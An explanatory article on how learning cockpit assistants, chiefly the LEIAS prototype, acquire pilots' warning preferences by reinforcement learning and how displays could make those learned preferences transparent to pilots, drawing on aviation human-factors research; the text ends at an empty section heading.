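# How adaptive cockpit systems can show pilots what they have learned

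## What is an adaptive cockpit agent, and why does learning make it harder to follow?

An adaptive cockpit agent is software that assists a pilot and changes its behaviour during use, either because the situation changes or because it has learned something from the pilot. Depending on its design, it may change what it displays, when it warns, or how much of the work it takes over. Engineers have been building such assistants since the 1990s, and the recent ones are still prototypes that run mostly in simulators. They extend cockpit automation, which is any technology that does a job a human operator would otherwise do, but unlike an ordinary autopilot, they require the pilot to keep up with changing behaviour. If the agent learns, the pilot also needs a way to find out what it has learned. The obvious place to show this is the human-machine interface (HMI), the displays and controls through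 which the pilot and system exchange information and instructions.

### Four kinds of automation

A doubtful GPS position is a useful running example, partly because pilots now encounter them so often. Satellite signals are faint by the time they reach an aircraft, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out or imitate them. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, reports one tracker's estimate that interference affects around 900 flights a day. Interference may make the aircraft symbol on the map jump by miles. It may also trigger the ground proximity warning to call "pull up" at a safe altitude, and pilots sometimes silence the warning.

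A copilot agent might compare the GPS position with data from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and from an inertial measurement unit, which works out the aircraft's movement from its accelerations and rotations. The three sources will never agree exactly, so the agent needs a threshold for how large the disagreement must be before it warns the pilot.

With static automation, the designer sets a fixed threshold, and the pilot can only switch the function on or off, as with an autopilot. With adaptable automation, the pilot sets the threshold, perhaps with a knob that makes the agent warn earlier or later. Adaptive automation adjusts itself according to a rule written in advance. For example, the agent might hold back minor warnings while the pilot is overloaded, or warn earlier during an approach. These terms follow *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro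 and colleagues, 2024), a literature review for the US Army.

Adaptive automation runs in a loop. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 Army report by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, divides this loop into monitoring, estimation and adaptation. Sensors pick up signals such as heart rate, pupil size or phase of flight. A model uses these to estimate something about the pilot, such as how busy they are, and when the estimate crosses a threshold, the automation takes over a task or hands one back. Estimation is the difficult step because physiological signals are noisy and differ between people, and models of them often don't work when applied to a different operator. The Army team therefore calculated workload from the tasks in its experiment instead of measuring it on the pilots.

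A fourth kind of agent learns its threshold from the pilot's own responses. Each time the pilot accepts a warning about a GPS error of a certain size, the agent becomes more likely to give that warning again, and each rejection makes it less likely. One technique for this is reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties which action to prefer in each situation. The agent forms a learned preference, which is its estimate of what this particular pilot wants and not a setting that someone entered.

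With a static design, a pilot can predict the next warning from the size of the GPS error alone. With an adaptable design, the pilot also needs to know the setting, which they chose and can look up. A rule-driven adaptive agent adds the current workload or phase of flight, and prediction already becomes less reliable because people can't measure their own workload the way a sensor does. With the learning agent, the pilot needs to know every past acceptance and rejection and how heavily the algorithm weighted each one, a history pilots don't keep in their heads.

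### One aircraft type, many behaviours

The example closely resembles a real prototype, the learning-enabled increasingly autonomous system (LEIAS) described in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025). LEIAS sorts position errors into four bands. It never warns in the lowest band and always warns in the highest, so learning can affect its warnings only in the two middle bands.

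Ana and Ben fly two aircraft of the same type, with the same software. Ana accepts nearly every middle-band warning, while Ben finds them a nuisance and rejects them. After enough flights, a GPS error of the same size will trigger a warning in Ana's cockpit but not in Ben's. Both agents also keep changing. If Ana spends a month on routes with heavy jamming and starts dismissing the warnings, her agent may well have stopped giving them by the end of it, with no software update to mark the change.

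In *The Applicability of an Adaptive Human-Machine Interface in the Cockpit*, a Delft paper from 2000, Abeloos, Mulder and van Paassen divide any adaptation into four stages (initiation, proposal, decision and execution) and ask whether the human or the automation performs each. When an agent learns from rejected warnings, the automation performs all four, even though the pilot's rejections cause the change. The pilot may not have meant to teach the agent anything, and may have rejected a warning just to clear the screen during a busy descent.

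It is also unclear whose preferences the agent should follow when another pilot takes Ben's seat. Ganeriwala and colleagues trained LEIAS with a scripted pilot, a program that gave preset answers, and left adaptation to different pilots for future work. The example of Ana and Ben is therefore extrapolated from how the algorithm works, not observed. If the lessons stay with the aircraft, the next pilot gets an agent that learned from Ben to stay silent. If they travel with the pilot, Ben keeps the agent he trained, but in a two-person crew his colleague has to work with an agent trained by someone else.

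Training and manuals have no obvious way to deal with this, because pilots train on an aircraft type and the manual describes that type. Abeloos and colleagues ruled out adapting to individual pilots because they assumed that all pilots have had the same training, so the interface could treat them as one user. They also held that any change the pilot did not ask for can surprise and confuse the pilot, so designers must define such changes in advance and crews must practise them. Their example was a navigation display that zooms in by itself when the collision avoidance system issues an advisory, which a crew can rehearse because it happens the same way every time.

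A learned threshold seems to fail this test, though this is an inference, since the Delft paper does not cover agents that learn from the pilot. The manual can still usefully explain how the learning works, what its limits are, and which outcomes are possible. For GPS, LEIAS can learn to warn or not warn in each of two middle bands, which gives four possible settings. It learns separately for lidar and for the inertial unit, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. A printed manual cannot show the pilot which of these is currently in use.

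Human copilots vary too, and crews manage this largely by talking. Before takeoff, a captain can ask a new colleague what he will call out and what he will let pass. With a learning agent, the captain has no comparable way to find out unless somebody builds one into the interface.

### When the pilot's picture is out of date

A pilot's mental model is their understanding of how the agent works and will behave. Suppose Carla takes over Ben's aircraft, and her mental model is that the agent warns about any sizeable GPS error. She sees no warning on the display and concludes that the GPS is healthy. In fact there is an error, but the agent has learned not to warn about errors of that size. Carla can't tell from the display whether the GPS is healthy or the agent has learned not to warn her.

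Carla has lost some of her situation awareness, which Endsley's standard definition describes as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The resulting harm will depend on the flight. LEIAS always warns about errors in the top band, which limits the harm. But it ties a learned preference to a sensor and an error band, and an error of, say, one city block may be harmless in cruise and serious when an air taxi is descending between buildings.

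In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene before it ran aground. The malfunction had nothing to do with learning, but the case is still relevant to adaptive cockpits because the crew kept trusting a system that was no longer reliable.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help people reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Reliance is what the operator does with the agent's output, such as accepting, checking or overriding it. An operator can trust the automation without relying on it, for instance when there is no time to engage it.

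Misuse means relying on automation too much, as Carla did, and disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on how people use automation, name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say these often arise because the designer has not considered how rare the real event is. Suppose the GPS goes wrong in one check out of 1,000, and the detector catches 99 per cent of real faults but wrongly flags 1 per cent of good positions. A thousand checks would then produce about one true warning and ten false ones. A pilot could reasonably start ignoring that detector, which is much of the case for letting an agent learn when to warn. In Hunt's report, Ron Hay, who heads the international federation of pilots' associations, fears that phantom warnings will make crews lose trust in critical safety systems.

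Learning may reduce the nuisance, but it makes trust harder to calibrate. According to Lee and See, an overall level of trust is too coarse; trust should also depend on the function and the moment, because the system's capability varies with both. Carla might be right to trust silence about the inertial unit and wrong to trust it about GPS, and a month later the reverse might be true.

Showing the pilot more of what the agent has learned would help, but it would also add to her workload, the mental demand that a task and its displays place on the operator. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that workload depends on a person's abilities as well as on the task, so the same display can load one pilot more than another. A panel of learned preferences is one more thing to read, and she is likely to need it when she is busy.

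### Which assistants exist, and which of them learn

So far, few cockpit systems adapt, let alone learn. A 2024 review by Vogl and colleagues screened research from 2014 to 2023 and kept 133 articles, only 13 of which applied adaptive automation. Most of the others were reviews, design specifications or what the reviewers call philosophical papers.

Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, describe about nine cockpit assistants, going back to CASSY in the 1990s, and criticize developers for often testing them with very few pilots. Others are now being tested. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, from CORDIS, covers simulator flights with AIR-DA, an assistant meant for periods when one pilot flies an airliner alone. Edwards Air Force Base reports that a Stanford system for diagnosing emergencies has reached the cockpit of a Learjet 25.

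AdaptiveCoPilot is an agent that adapts to a pilot's workload. It guides the pilot through a preflight checklist in virtual reality while a sensor under the headset uses near-infrared light to track blood flow at the front of the brain. It uses that signal to classify the pilot as underloaded, overloaded or optimally loaded. A language model then chooses the form of the next instruction, guided by 28 strategies that Wen and colleagues set beforehand. Overloaded pilots get mainly visual cues for the essential steps, while underloaded pilots get more detail in more forms. In a test with eight licensed pilots, they were more often at an optimal load for working memory and perception, and finished sooner, than in the comparison conditions. The system responds to the pilot's present state rather than a preference learned over time, but its developers still warn that unexpected changes in such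 a system can disrupt or confuse users.

HARVIS learns less than it appears to. It recommends a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away) when an approach drifts outside tolerances. Those tolerances come from expert pilots the developers consulted in advance, so HARVIS does not learn from the pilot using it.

With the rerouting assistant from HAIKU, a European project that ran from 2022 to 2025, the pilot states preferences directly. When weather threatens the route or closes the destination, the pilot uses a triangular control to rank three goals: passenger comfort, airline profitability and the pilot's own "cognitive comfort", roughly how little mental effort the plan will take. The assistant then proposes routes to match. The pilot cannot rank safety, which the display shows as a grey bar fixed at 100 per cent. Because the pilot sets the preferences, the assistant is adaptable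 in that respect. In *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance*, dos Reis, Villani and colleagues (2024), who were developing the assistant, treat the pilot as part of the system being designed, so communication between pilot and assistant must be engineered too.

*Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, by Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, describes taking six airline pilots through a mock-up in 2024. The pilots understood comfort and profitability well but had trouble with cognitive comfort, a preference they set themselves. A preference inferred by an algorithm may be no easier to understand, though six pilots and a mock-up are thin evidence for this.

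Two of the prototypes learn from the individual pilot. The Cognitive Shadow, as Causse and colleagues describe it, records whether a pilot continues or abandons a series of unstable approaches, each described by 15 variables, and fits a model to that pilot's judgement. It then notifies the pilot when a choice departs from the model's prediction. For three experienced pilots, the individual models were correct about 89 per cent of the time. A single model of the group reached 100 per cent, which proves little with three people but raises doubt about how much there was to learn about each pilot. LEIAS learns something narrower, which is when a pilot wants a warning, and it is the only one of these prototypes with a standing display of the preferences it has learned.

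## What does a pilot need to know about behaviour that a machine has learned?

A standing display of learned preferences, like the one in LEIAS, has room for only a few facts, so its designers have to choose which to show. Researchers have written several general accounts of what an agent should reveal to the person supervising it, mostly with military robots and planning software in mind. None of the accounts below lists what to reveal about learned preferences, but together they cover most of it.

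Their common subject is transparency, meaning how far an interface lets the operator see what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. This is a property of the interface, so an agent whose code anyone can download may still be opaque to a pilot during a descent.

### What it is doing, why, and what happens next

The best-known account is the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) worked out what an agent would have to show to support each of Endsley's three stages of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and foreseeing).

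Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. In the GPS example, the display might show that the GPS position is 80 metres from the lidar position, and that the agent proposes to stop using GPS. Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered. Here, lidar and the inertial unit agree, and only GPS disagrees. Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, and how sure it is. If the error is growing by 20 metres a minute, it will reach 160 metres in four minutes, about when the aircraft is due to land.

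A display can skip a SAT level, even though Endsley's stages build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. A pilot four minutes from landing could reasonably act on "drop GPS, or be 160 metres off" and read the reasoning later.

They also don't expect transparency to raise trust, because a display that reveals an unreliable agent should lower it. If a panel showed Carla that the agent had stopped warning about GPS after only two rejections, she would be right to put less trust in the absence of a GPS warning.

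Four years later, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) extended the model to two-way communication in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*. The agent still shows its goals, reasoning and projections, but the human now communicates theirs too, and the agent takes them into account. The researchers consider this version most relevant to agents that can learn from human input, or at least understand it.

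They give the example of an agent whose plan respects constraints x, y and z. The operator has an intelligence report that makes z irrelevant and tells the agent to ignore z. The operator can do this only because the agent has revealed that z was part of its reasoning. Carla could be in the same position. She knows tonight's route crosses an area of heavy jamming, so Ben's old rejections are a poor guide to what she wants. She can tell the agent to disregard them, but only if she can see that they are the reason it is silent. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues therefore want every level of the display to allow what they call "tweaking", letting the human correct the agent's understanding or add something it doesn't know.

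### The agent's picture of the pilot

The original SAT model has no obvious place for facts about Ben, such as his rejections. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, makes room for this kind of information by separating what a robot shows about itself and its work (robot-to-human transparency) from what it shows about its understanding of the human (robot-of-human transparency).

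Transparency about the robot covers its purpose, current task, method of analysis and surroundings. In Lyons's example, a rescue robot hovers over one spot for a long time. This looks like a fault until the display shows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life. Transparency about the operator covers the division of labour between operator and robot, and the operator's cognitive, emotional and physical state. A car that has detected a tired driver, for instance, should let the driver know.

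Lyons doesn't mention preferences, but it is easy to infer that they belong under transparency about the operator, because a learned preference is an estimate about a person. Researchers in NASA's programme on human-autonomy teaming later included preferences among the things an agent must understand about its human colleagues, and they expected this to be hard to achieve. Preferences may also be harder to check than Lyons's examples. A driver who sees a fatigue warning can compare it with how they feel at that moment, but Ben would have to compare "prefers not to hear about small GPS errors" with several weeks of his own behaviour, most of which he has forgotten.

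The estimate about Ben also determines what the agent does about the GPS, so a display limited to either kind of transparency would not tell Carla enough. If it covers only the agent's own work, she correctly sees three monitored sensors and no alerts, but not why there are no alerts. If it shows only a profile of Ben, such as "prefers few warnings", she can't tell which GPS errors the agent won't warn about. The display needs to connect the two by showing her that, because of Ben's past responses, the agent will not warn about GPS errors of a certain size.

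### Live displays, explanations and training

Lyons says that both training and the interface can provide transparency, and considers training especially useful for conveying a robot's purpose and method of analysis. Training works well for this as long as the method and its results don't change. In slides titled *Explainable and Transparent AI* (2019), Endsley concludes that operators "can't just train once and be done", because a learning system may change every day, week or month.

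She distinguishes transparency from explanation. Transparency works in real time and is part of the operator's interface, while explanation often covers past events, focuses on reasons, and is separate from the system's outputs. A line on the navigation display reading "GPS warnings off below 100 m" would be transparency in her narrower sense. A page shown after landing that lists the responses from which the agent learned this would be an explanation.

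The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) makes much the same division. It argues that explanations given in fast-moving situations mostly improve the operator's mental model for next time, while decisions in the moment depend on the live display.

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley adds that users may not notice that a learning system has changed. She recommends refresher training, and notes that a live display can show changes that people have not kept up with. If an agent can learn something on every flight, pilots have to rely mainly on the display to keep up. Like the manual, a refresher course can teach how the agent learns, but not what Ben's agent has learned lately.

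The National Academies committee reports disagreement about how much to rely on the live display. Some think real-time transparency matters more when a system learns. Others, such as Miller, expect crews in demanding military environments to be too busy to use it, and would instead provide the information in training and briefings beforehand and in reviews afterwards. The committee leaves the question to further research.

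The two sides may disagree less than they appear to about learned preferences. A GPS error can grow within minutes, but a preference built from weeks of responses usually changes slowly. Before takeoff, Carla could read what the agent has learned from Ben. She would then need the live display only for reminders and for anything the agent learns during the flight. A designer could also prevent changes in the agent's behaviour during the flight by making it wait until after landing to act on anything new it learns.

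### Who directs the learning?

NASA's work on human-autonomy teaming is also concerned with authority. *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task* names three tenets: automation transparency, bi-directional communication and an operator-directed interface. The operator should understand the agent's reasoning, be able to respond to it, and decide how to divide the work. NASA's list has varied. The earlier *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming* had two key tenets and treated transparency as a result of good communication. *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)* (Shively, 2021) had five, adding shared situation awareness and meaningful human control.

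NASA tried out the tenets in a flight planner that recommends airports when an aircraft has to divert. The planner shows the factors behind each recommendation, such as weather and fuel, with their weights on sliders. If the operator thinks fuel has too much weight, they can move its slider and ask for new recommendations.

A learned preference is like a slider that the agent moves by itself. The pilot should at least be able to see that it has moved and push it back. Read strictly, "operator-directed" means the agent shouldn't move it at all without permission. After Ben's tenth rejection, the agent would ask whether he wants these warnings to stop, and keep giving them until he answers. This goes further than NASA's tenets, which don't cover how an agent should learn. It would also bring back some of the interruptions that learning was supposed to remove, although one question would interrupt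 him less than ten unwanted warnings.

### Seven things to know about a learned preference

Suppose, using invented figures, that one of the middle bands covers GPS errors between 50 and 100 metres. Ben has received 12 warnings in this band. He rejected ten, all during descents, and accepted two, both in cruise. The agent has stopped giving these warnings, and Carla is about to fly the aircraft. The accounts above suggest seven things she would need to know.

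| What the pilot needs to know | In Carla's case | Stated or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent has learned, and from whom | Ben does not want warnings about GPS errors of 50–100 m | Inferred from Lyons, who covers the operator's state but not preferences |
| The evidence | Ben rejected 10 of 12 warnings, all 10 in descents | Chen and colleagues state that the agent should show its reasoning; a record of one pilot's responses is inferred |
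| How certain the estimate is | Ben would probably reject the next warning, but 12 responses are not many | The National Academies state this for the agent's assessments and projections; inferred for preferences |
| Where it applies | GPS only, this band only, but every phase of flight | Endsley states that operators need to know the limits of a system's performance; inferred for preferences |
| What changed recently | The agent gave these warnings until last Tuesday | Endsley states that displays can reflect changes in capability; a before-and-after record is inferred |
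| What the agent will do because of it | It will not warn about an 80 m error on tonight's approach | Stated by Chen and colleagues for an agent's plans and projections |
| How to correct it | Carla can restore the warnings, for this flight or permanently | Stated by Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues; the choice of duration is inferred |

The evidence matters because the agent may have drawn the wrong lesson from it. Ben's responses fit equally well with a dislike of these warnings and with a habit of clearing the screen whenever he is busy. If the agent doesn't record the phase of flight, it can't tell which explanation is right. Carla can, if the display shows her that every rejection came during a descent. She may then conclude that the agent has learned to stay silent in the phase where an error of this size is most dangerous.

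Holder, Huang and colleagues suggest something similar on a larger scale in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*. They say people should know where a machine-learning system's training data came from, how varied the data are and how recent they are, and that release notes could provide this information. The training data for Ben's agent include his own responses, so the equivalent of a release note would be a short record of which responses changed the agent's behaviour and when.

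Whether the GPS is really 80 metres off and whether the pilot wants to hear about it are separate uncertainties. The agent could have very high confidence that the error is real but low confidence that the pilot wants to hear about it, and a single confidence figure would hide the difference.

Even a separate figure for the preference can mislead, because it can be nearly the same after two warnings as after 12. A simple way to estimate the chance that Ben will reject the next warning is to add one to the number of rejections and two to the number of warnings, then divide the first total by the second. (This assumes that every rejection rate was equally likely at the start, and a real agent may use a different method.) Ten rejections out of 12 give 11/14, or about 79 per cent, and two out of two give 3/4, or 75 per cent. But the plausible range (a 95 per cent interval) runs from about 55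 to 95 per cent after 12 warnings and from about 29 to 99 per cent after two. A pilot would probably find "ten of 12" more useful than either range, and it is shorter.

Correcting an agent also involves more than switching it off. Holder and colleagues ask whether a human who disagrees with the agent has any way to tell it why, so that it can use the reason in future. If Ben could mark a rejection as "busy" instead of "not wanted", the agent would have less to unlearn. But he would have to do this during a busy descent, so it might be better to sort his responses after landing. Holder and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that far fewer studies have examined information flowing from users back into an agent's adaptation than from agents to users.

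### Do the accounts fit an agent that learns?

Most of these ideas began with agents whose logic stays the same, so a good explanation remains good. If such an agent rejects GPS today because two other sensors disagree with it, it will do the same in that situation next month. With Ben's agent, an accurate explanation can become false without anyone changing the software. The 2018 version of SAT allows an agent's experience to change its reasoning, and the 2014 report draws on a proposal by Lee to show operators the history of a system's purpose, process and performance. Neither explains how an operator should find out that last month's explanation no longer holds. In 2022 the National Academies committee still listed the extra transparency needs of machine-learning systems as a subject for research. Of the seven items, "what changed recently" is the most specific to learning, and it has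 some of the weakest support.

Another problem is that the three SAT levels describe an agent's actions and plans, but a learned preference matters most to Carla when the agent is withholding a warning and nothing appears on the screen. The display should probably show the general rule, "no GPS warnings below 100 m", whether or not there is an error at the time. Carla then knows that a missing warning doesn't rule out an error, and she isn't interrupted each time the rule applies. A message that reads "GPS warning withheld" would itself be a warning about the GPS, and Ben would find it as much of a nuisance as the original. The general rule doesn't tell Carla whether there is an error right now, so she also needs a way to look at the raw comparison between sensors when she wants it.

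Critics of the SAT model say its levels are ambiguous in content and weakly grounded in theory. The research that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues review partly supports this criticism. The original model put uncertainty in level 3, as did one experiment with a planning agent. A replication treated uncertainty as a separate addition, as did a study of a robot that carries supplies for soldiers. The robot study's display showed uncertainty about the robot's surroundings, which the experimenters had counted as level 1 information. In a study of a convoy adviser, "high transparency" meant giving the reason for a route change and the age of the information behind it, but no projection.

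The same difficulty arises with Ben's agent. The fact that it will stay silent about an 80-metre error could count as a plan, which belongs to level 1, or as a projection, which belongs to level 3. The classification makes no difference in Carla's cockpit, but it matters when comparing experiments, because two displays with the same level number may contain different facts. None of the reviewed experiments tested the combination that Chen and colleagues recommended for urgent situations, which is to show the proposed action and the outcome without the reasoning.

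The National Academies committee also found that studies of transparency vary widely in the information they include, and asked for research on which kinds are worth showing in real time. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, think transparency may be a powerful remedy for hidden automation in the components of a complex system, but warn against assuming the same of agents. The terms are also unsettled. In a Delft dissertation, Verhagen (2026) still asks how to define agent transparency and explainability.

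The seven items don't need the levels, and researchers could test them one at a time. But an agent like LEIAS that learns about two error bands for each of three sensors has six preferences, and seven facts about each would make 42. A pilot can't read that many on an approach, and some of the experiments on transparency suggest that extra information can make people's decisions worse.

The most sensible way to divide this information is by when the pilot can use it, though no study cited here has tested that. In flight, Carla needs the current rule, what the agent will do because of it, and a quick way to override it. For a simple threshold, one line such as "no GPS warnings below 100 m" covers the first two. Before takeoff, she can read about recent changes and whose responses caused them. The full evidence can wait until after landing, unless it is so thin or one-sided that the agent should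 not have acted on it.

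## How does one prototype learn a pilot's alert preferences and display them?

LEIAS, the prototype with the four error bands, comes closest to a working example of such a display. It was developed from an agent that did not learn. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) built this agent as a copilot for an air taxi flying among tall buildings, which interfere with satellite signals. When the GPS position drifted away from the lidar and inertial positions, the agent told the pilot that GPS was unreliable and calculated the position from the other two sensors. The pilot could then agree or disagree.

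The team took its rules for this exchange from crew resource management, which trains airline crews to work together. The agent waits for an acknowledgement to make sure the pilot has the information. The pilot makes the final decision, so if the pilot disagrees that a sensor is unreliable, the aircraft keeps using it.

Ganeriwala and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier agent, kept this exchange and made the agent learn from the pilot's answer. The answer still determines what happens to the sensor, but the agent now also uses the answer to decide whether to warn about a similar error next time.

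### From three positions to one warning

LEIAS compares the three positions in pairs. Suppose GPS is 80 metres from lidar and 78 metres from the inertial unit, while lidar and the inertial unit are only 5 metres apart. Because GPS disagrees with both, the agent treats it as the doubtful sensor. This works as long as the other two are right, which the test scenario assumes, although Ganeriwala and colleagues acknowledge that lidar and inertial units can also be wrong.

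The agent then sorts the error by size into the normal band, level 1, level 2 or the safety band. Learning affects only levels 1 and 2. The paper measures errors in abstract units instead of metres and states only one boundary, 9, where level 2 begins.

If the pilot doesn't answer a warning within five seconds, the agent can switch to a reliable sensor by itself when the error is "within a safety threshold". This could mean that the agent acts alone only on minor errors, which are small enough to be safe, or only on serious ones, which are large enough to fall in the safety band. The second meaning is probably right, because the paper uses almost the same phrase for errors that always trigger a warning.

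If so, learning has no effect on the automatic switch, because the agent warns in that band whatever Ben has taught it. But an unanswered warning in level 1 or level 2 would leave the doubtful sensor in use. The paper specifies no reward or penalty for a missing answer, so the agent presumably learns nothing from one.

### Learning from the pilot's answers

The agent runs on Soar, which *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes as a fixed set of building blocks for AI agents with abilities approaching those of humans. LEIAS needs only a small part of it. Soar repeats a cycle in which it takes in the current situation, proposes possible actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. For LEIAS, the situation might be "GPS error in level 1", and the possible actions are to warn or not.

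Each action has a score for each situation. With three sensors, two bands and two actions, that makes 12 scores. The agent receives a reward of +1 when the pilot accepts a warning and −1 when the pilot rejects it. Soar then adjusts the score of the action that led to the reward.

Ganeriwala and colleagues don't give the learning rate, which sets how far one answer moves a score. The numbers below are therefore only an illustration. They use 0.3, the default in Soar's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of its manual. If Q is the score and r the reward, the simplest form of the rule is:

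Q moves to Q + 0.3 × (r − Q)

Each answer moves the score 30 per cent of the way towards +1 or −1. Suppose Ana has never had a level 1 warning about GPS, so the score for giving one starts at 0.

| Ana's answer | Calculation | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) | 0.30 |
| Accepts | 0.30 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.30) | 0.51 |
| Accepts | 0.51 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.51) | 0.66 |
| Rejects | 0.66 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0.66) | 0.16 |

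A single rejection erases about three-quarters of the score gained from three acceptances, because the score changes more when the new reward is further from it. A score of 0.66 is already close to the reward for an acceptance, so another acceptance raises it only a little, while a rejection lowers it much more.

Soar's full rule also adds a share of the score for the agent's next decision, which helps when an action's reward comes only several steps later. Leaving this out seems reasonable for LEIAS, since one warning doesn't lead to the next. It also fits the two scores that Ganeriwala and colleagues quote, 0.95 and −1.00, because under Soar's default setting for future rewards, the score of an action that always earned +1 could climb as high as 10.

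Recent answers count for much more than old ones. Ben, in the earlier example, rejected ten of 12 warnings. The illustrative rule gives him a final score of −0.96, a strong preference for silence, if his two acceptances came first, but 0.03, or no preference, if they came last. A pilot who read "ten of 12" could therefore get quite a different idea of what Ben wants from one who read the score.

At a learning rate of 0.3, two rejections in a row make any score negative, even after a hundred acceptances, because a score of 1 falls to 0.40 and then to −0.02. Ana could undo a year of teaching by clearing the screen twice during one busy descent. At a rate of 0.1, it would take seven rejections in a row, so the agent would be steadier but slower to pick up a real change in what she wants. A manual could usefully print the learning rate because, unlike most facts about a learning agent, it need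 not differ between Ana's aircraft and Ben's.

It is also somewhat unclear what the agent should learn from a rejection. Taken literally, a pilot who rejects a warning is disagreeing that the sensor is unreliable, but LEIAS treats the answer as evidence about whether the pilot wants such warnings. Ben may know that GPS is off by a block and not care while he is in cruise. If he accepts the warning, he teaches the agent to give more of them. If he rejects it, the aircraft may keep using a sensor that he knows is wrong, since the safety requirements for LEIAS allow an unreliable sensor to stay in use when the pilot has disagreed. He would need a third answer, such as "agreed, but don't tell me about these", and the paper describes only acceptance and rejection.

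### Why the agent sometimes takes the lower-scoring action

An agent that always took the action with the higher score could settle on one before learning what the pilot usually prefers. For example, if Ana happened to reject her first warning, the agent might stop warning her. Learning agents therefore explore, meaning they sometimes take an action that currently has a lower score.

Ganeriwala and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. One was Boltzmann selection, in which the agent chooses at random but favours the higher score. A setting called temperature determines how strongly it does so. If W is the score for warning, N the score for not warning and T the temperature, the chance of a warning is:

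e^(W/T) ÷ (e^(W/T) + e^(N/T))

After three acceptances, Ana's score for warning is 0.66. If the score for not warning is still 0, the agent would warn 99.9 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 66 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. At 25, the default listed on Soar's *decide* page, it would warn 51 per cent of the time, so the three acceptances would barely affect its choice.

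The team also tried simulated annealing, which starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it, so that the agent explores widely at first and then settles. They warn that a badly chosen schedule can make learning very slow or leave the agent with a poor solution. The temperature controls how closely the agent follows its scores. It is different from the learning rate, which controls how far an answer moves a score, although the team writes that the process starts with a high "learning rate or temperature". They don't say which method worked best.

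They also don't say whether the agent stops exploring once training is over. At a temperature of 1, Ana's display could show that the agent has learned to warn her, but the agent would still stay silent about one time in three. She would then have read the display correctly and still made the wrong prediction. Exploration is harmless in a simulator, but it seems hard to justify on an approach to land. The simplest remedy would be to let the agent explore only during training and always take the higher-scoring action in flight.

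### What the pilot sees

The basic display has a map with separate position markers for GPS, lidar and the inertial unit. The distance between the markers shows how far the sensors disagree, which the display describes as within a building, within a block or across town so that a pilot can picture it. A warning icon indicates an unreliable sensor. A severity bar beside the icon is divided into sections for the error bands. The colour of each section shows what the agent has learned. Red means it will warn about an error of that size, and green means it will not.

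On the screen used in the experiments, the left panel shows the position according to each sensor, the target waypoint and controls such as an "Initiate Landing" button. The centre shows altitude and airspeed. The right panel shows what the agent has learned, with vertical bars for the three sensors and, above them, numbers labelled "Warn Low", "Do Not Warn Low", "Warn High" and "Do Not Warn High". "Low" and "High" presumably stand for level 1 and level 2, so a full set, with four numbers for each sensor, would be the 12 scores.

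When Carla takes over Ben's aircraft, the coloured bar could show her several of the things she needs to know: which sensor and what size of error a preference applies to, and what the agent will do. The bar is quick to read and shows this information whether or not anything is wrong with GPS.

The colours could still mislead Carla. In a cockpit, green usually means a system is working normally and red means danger. On this bar, green means the agent won't give an alert, even if GPS is off by a block. She might easily take a green section to mean that an error of that size is harmless, when it only shows that Ben didn't want to be alerted to it.

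Carla also could not tell that the preference is Ben's. Ganeriwala and colleagues write that the bars show both past and present conditions, but they don't explain how a pilot would spot a recent change. They also don't describe a control for setting a preference directly. To restore a warning, Carla would apparently have to wait for the agent to give it and then accept it, which would not help much if the agent had stopped giving that warning.

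The numbers are harder to use than the colours. Ganeriwala and colleagues treat them as the agent's confidence, so that 0.95 for "Warn Low" means the agent is confident about warning at lower levels of error. But each number is a running average of rewards between −1 and +1, not a probability, and a pilot might well misread 0.95 as "95 per cent sure". If a pilot accepted a steady share of warnings, the average would settle around twice that share minus one. An average of 0.95 would therefore correspond to accepting 97.5 per cent of warnings, and 0.50 to accepting 75 per cent.

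The score also doesn't show how many answers it is based on. Under the illustrative rule, eight or nine acceptances in a row bring it to about 0.95, but with a learning rate of 0.1, it takes 28. A score of 0 is worse, because it could mean that the agent has never asked or that the pilot's answers have cancelled out. Carla should treat an untrained agent differently from one that has tried and failed to find a pattern, but she can't tell them apart from the score.

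This would be easy to improve. When Soar prints a learned rule for a programmer, it normally includes the number of times it has updated the rule's score, according to Soar's *rl* page. Soar can also log every update to a file. The pilot's display could show the count beside the score, and the log could supply the record of recent changes that Carla would want before takeoff. Ganeriwala and colleagues don't describe either feature on their display, but they list more intuitive visualizations and ways to interact as future work.

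### Contradictions in the published results

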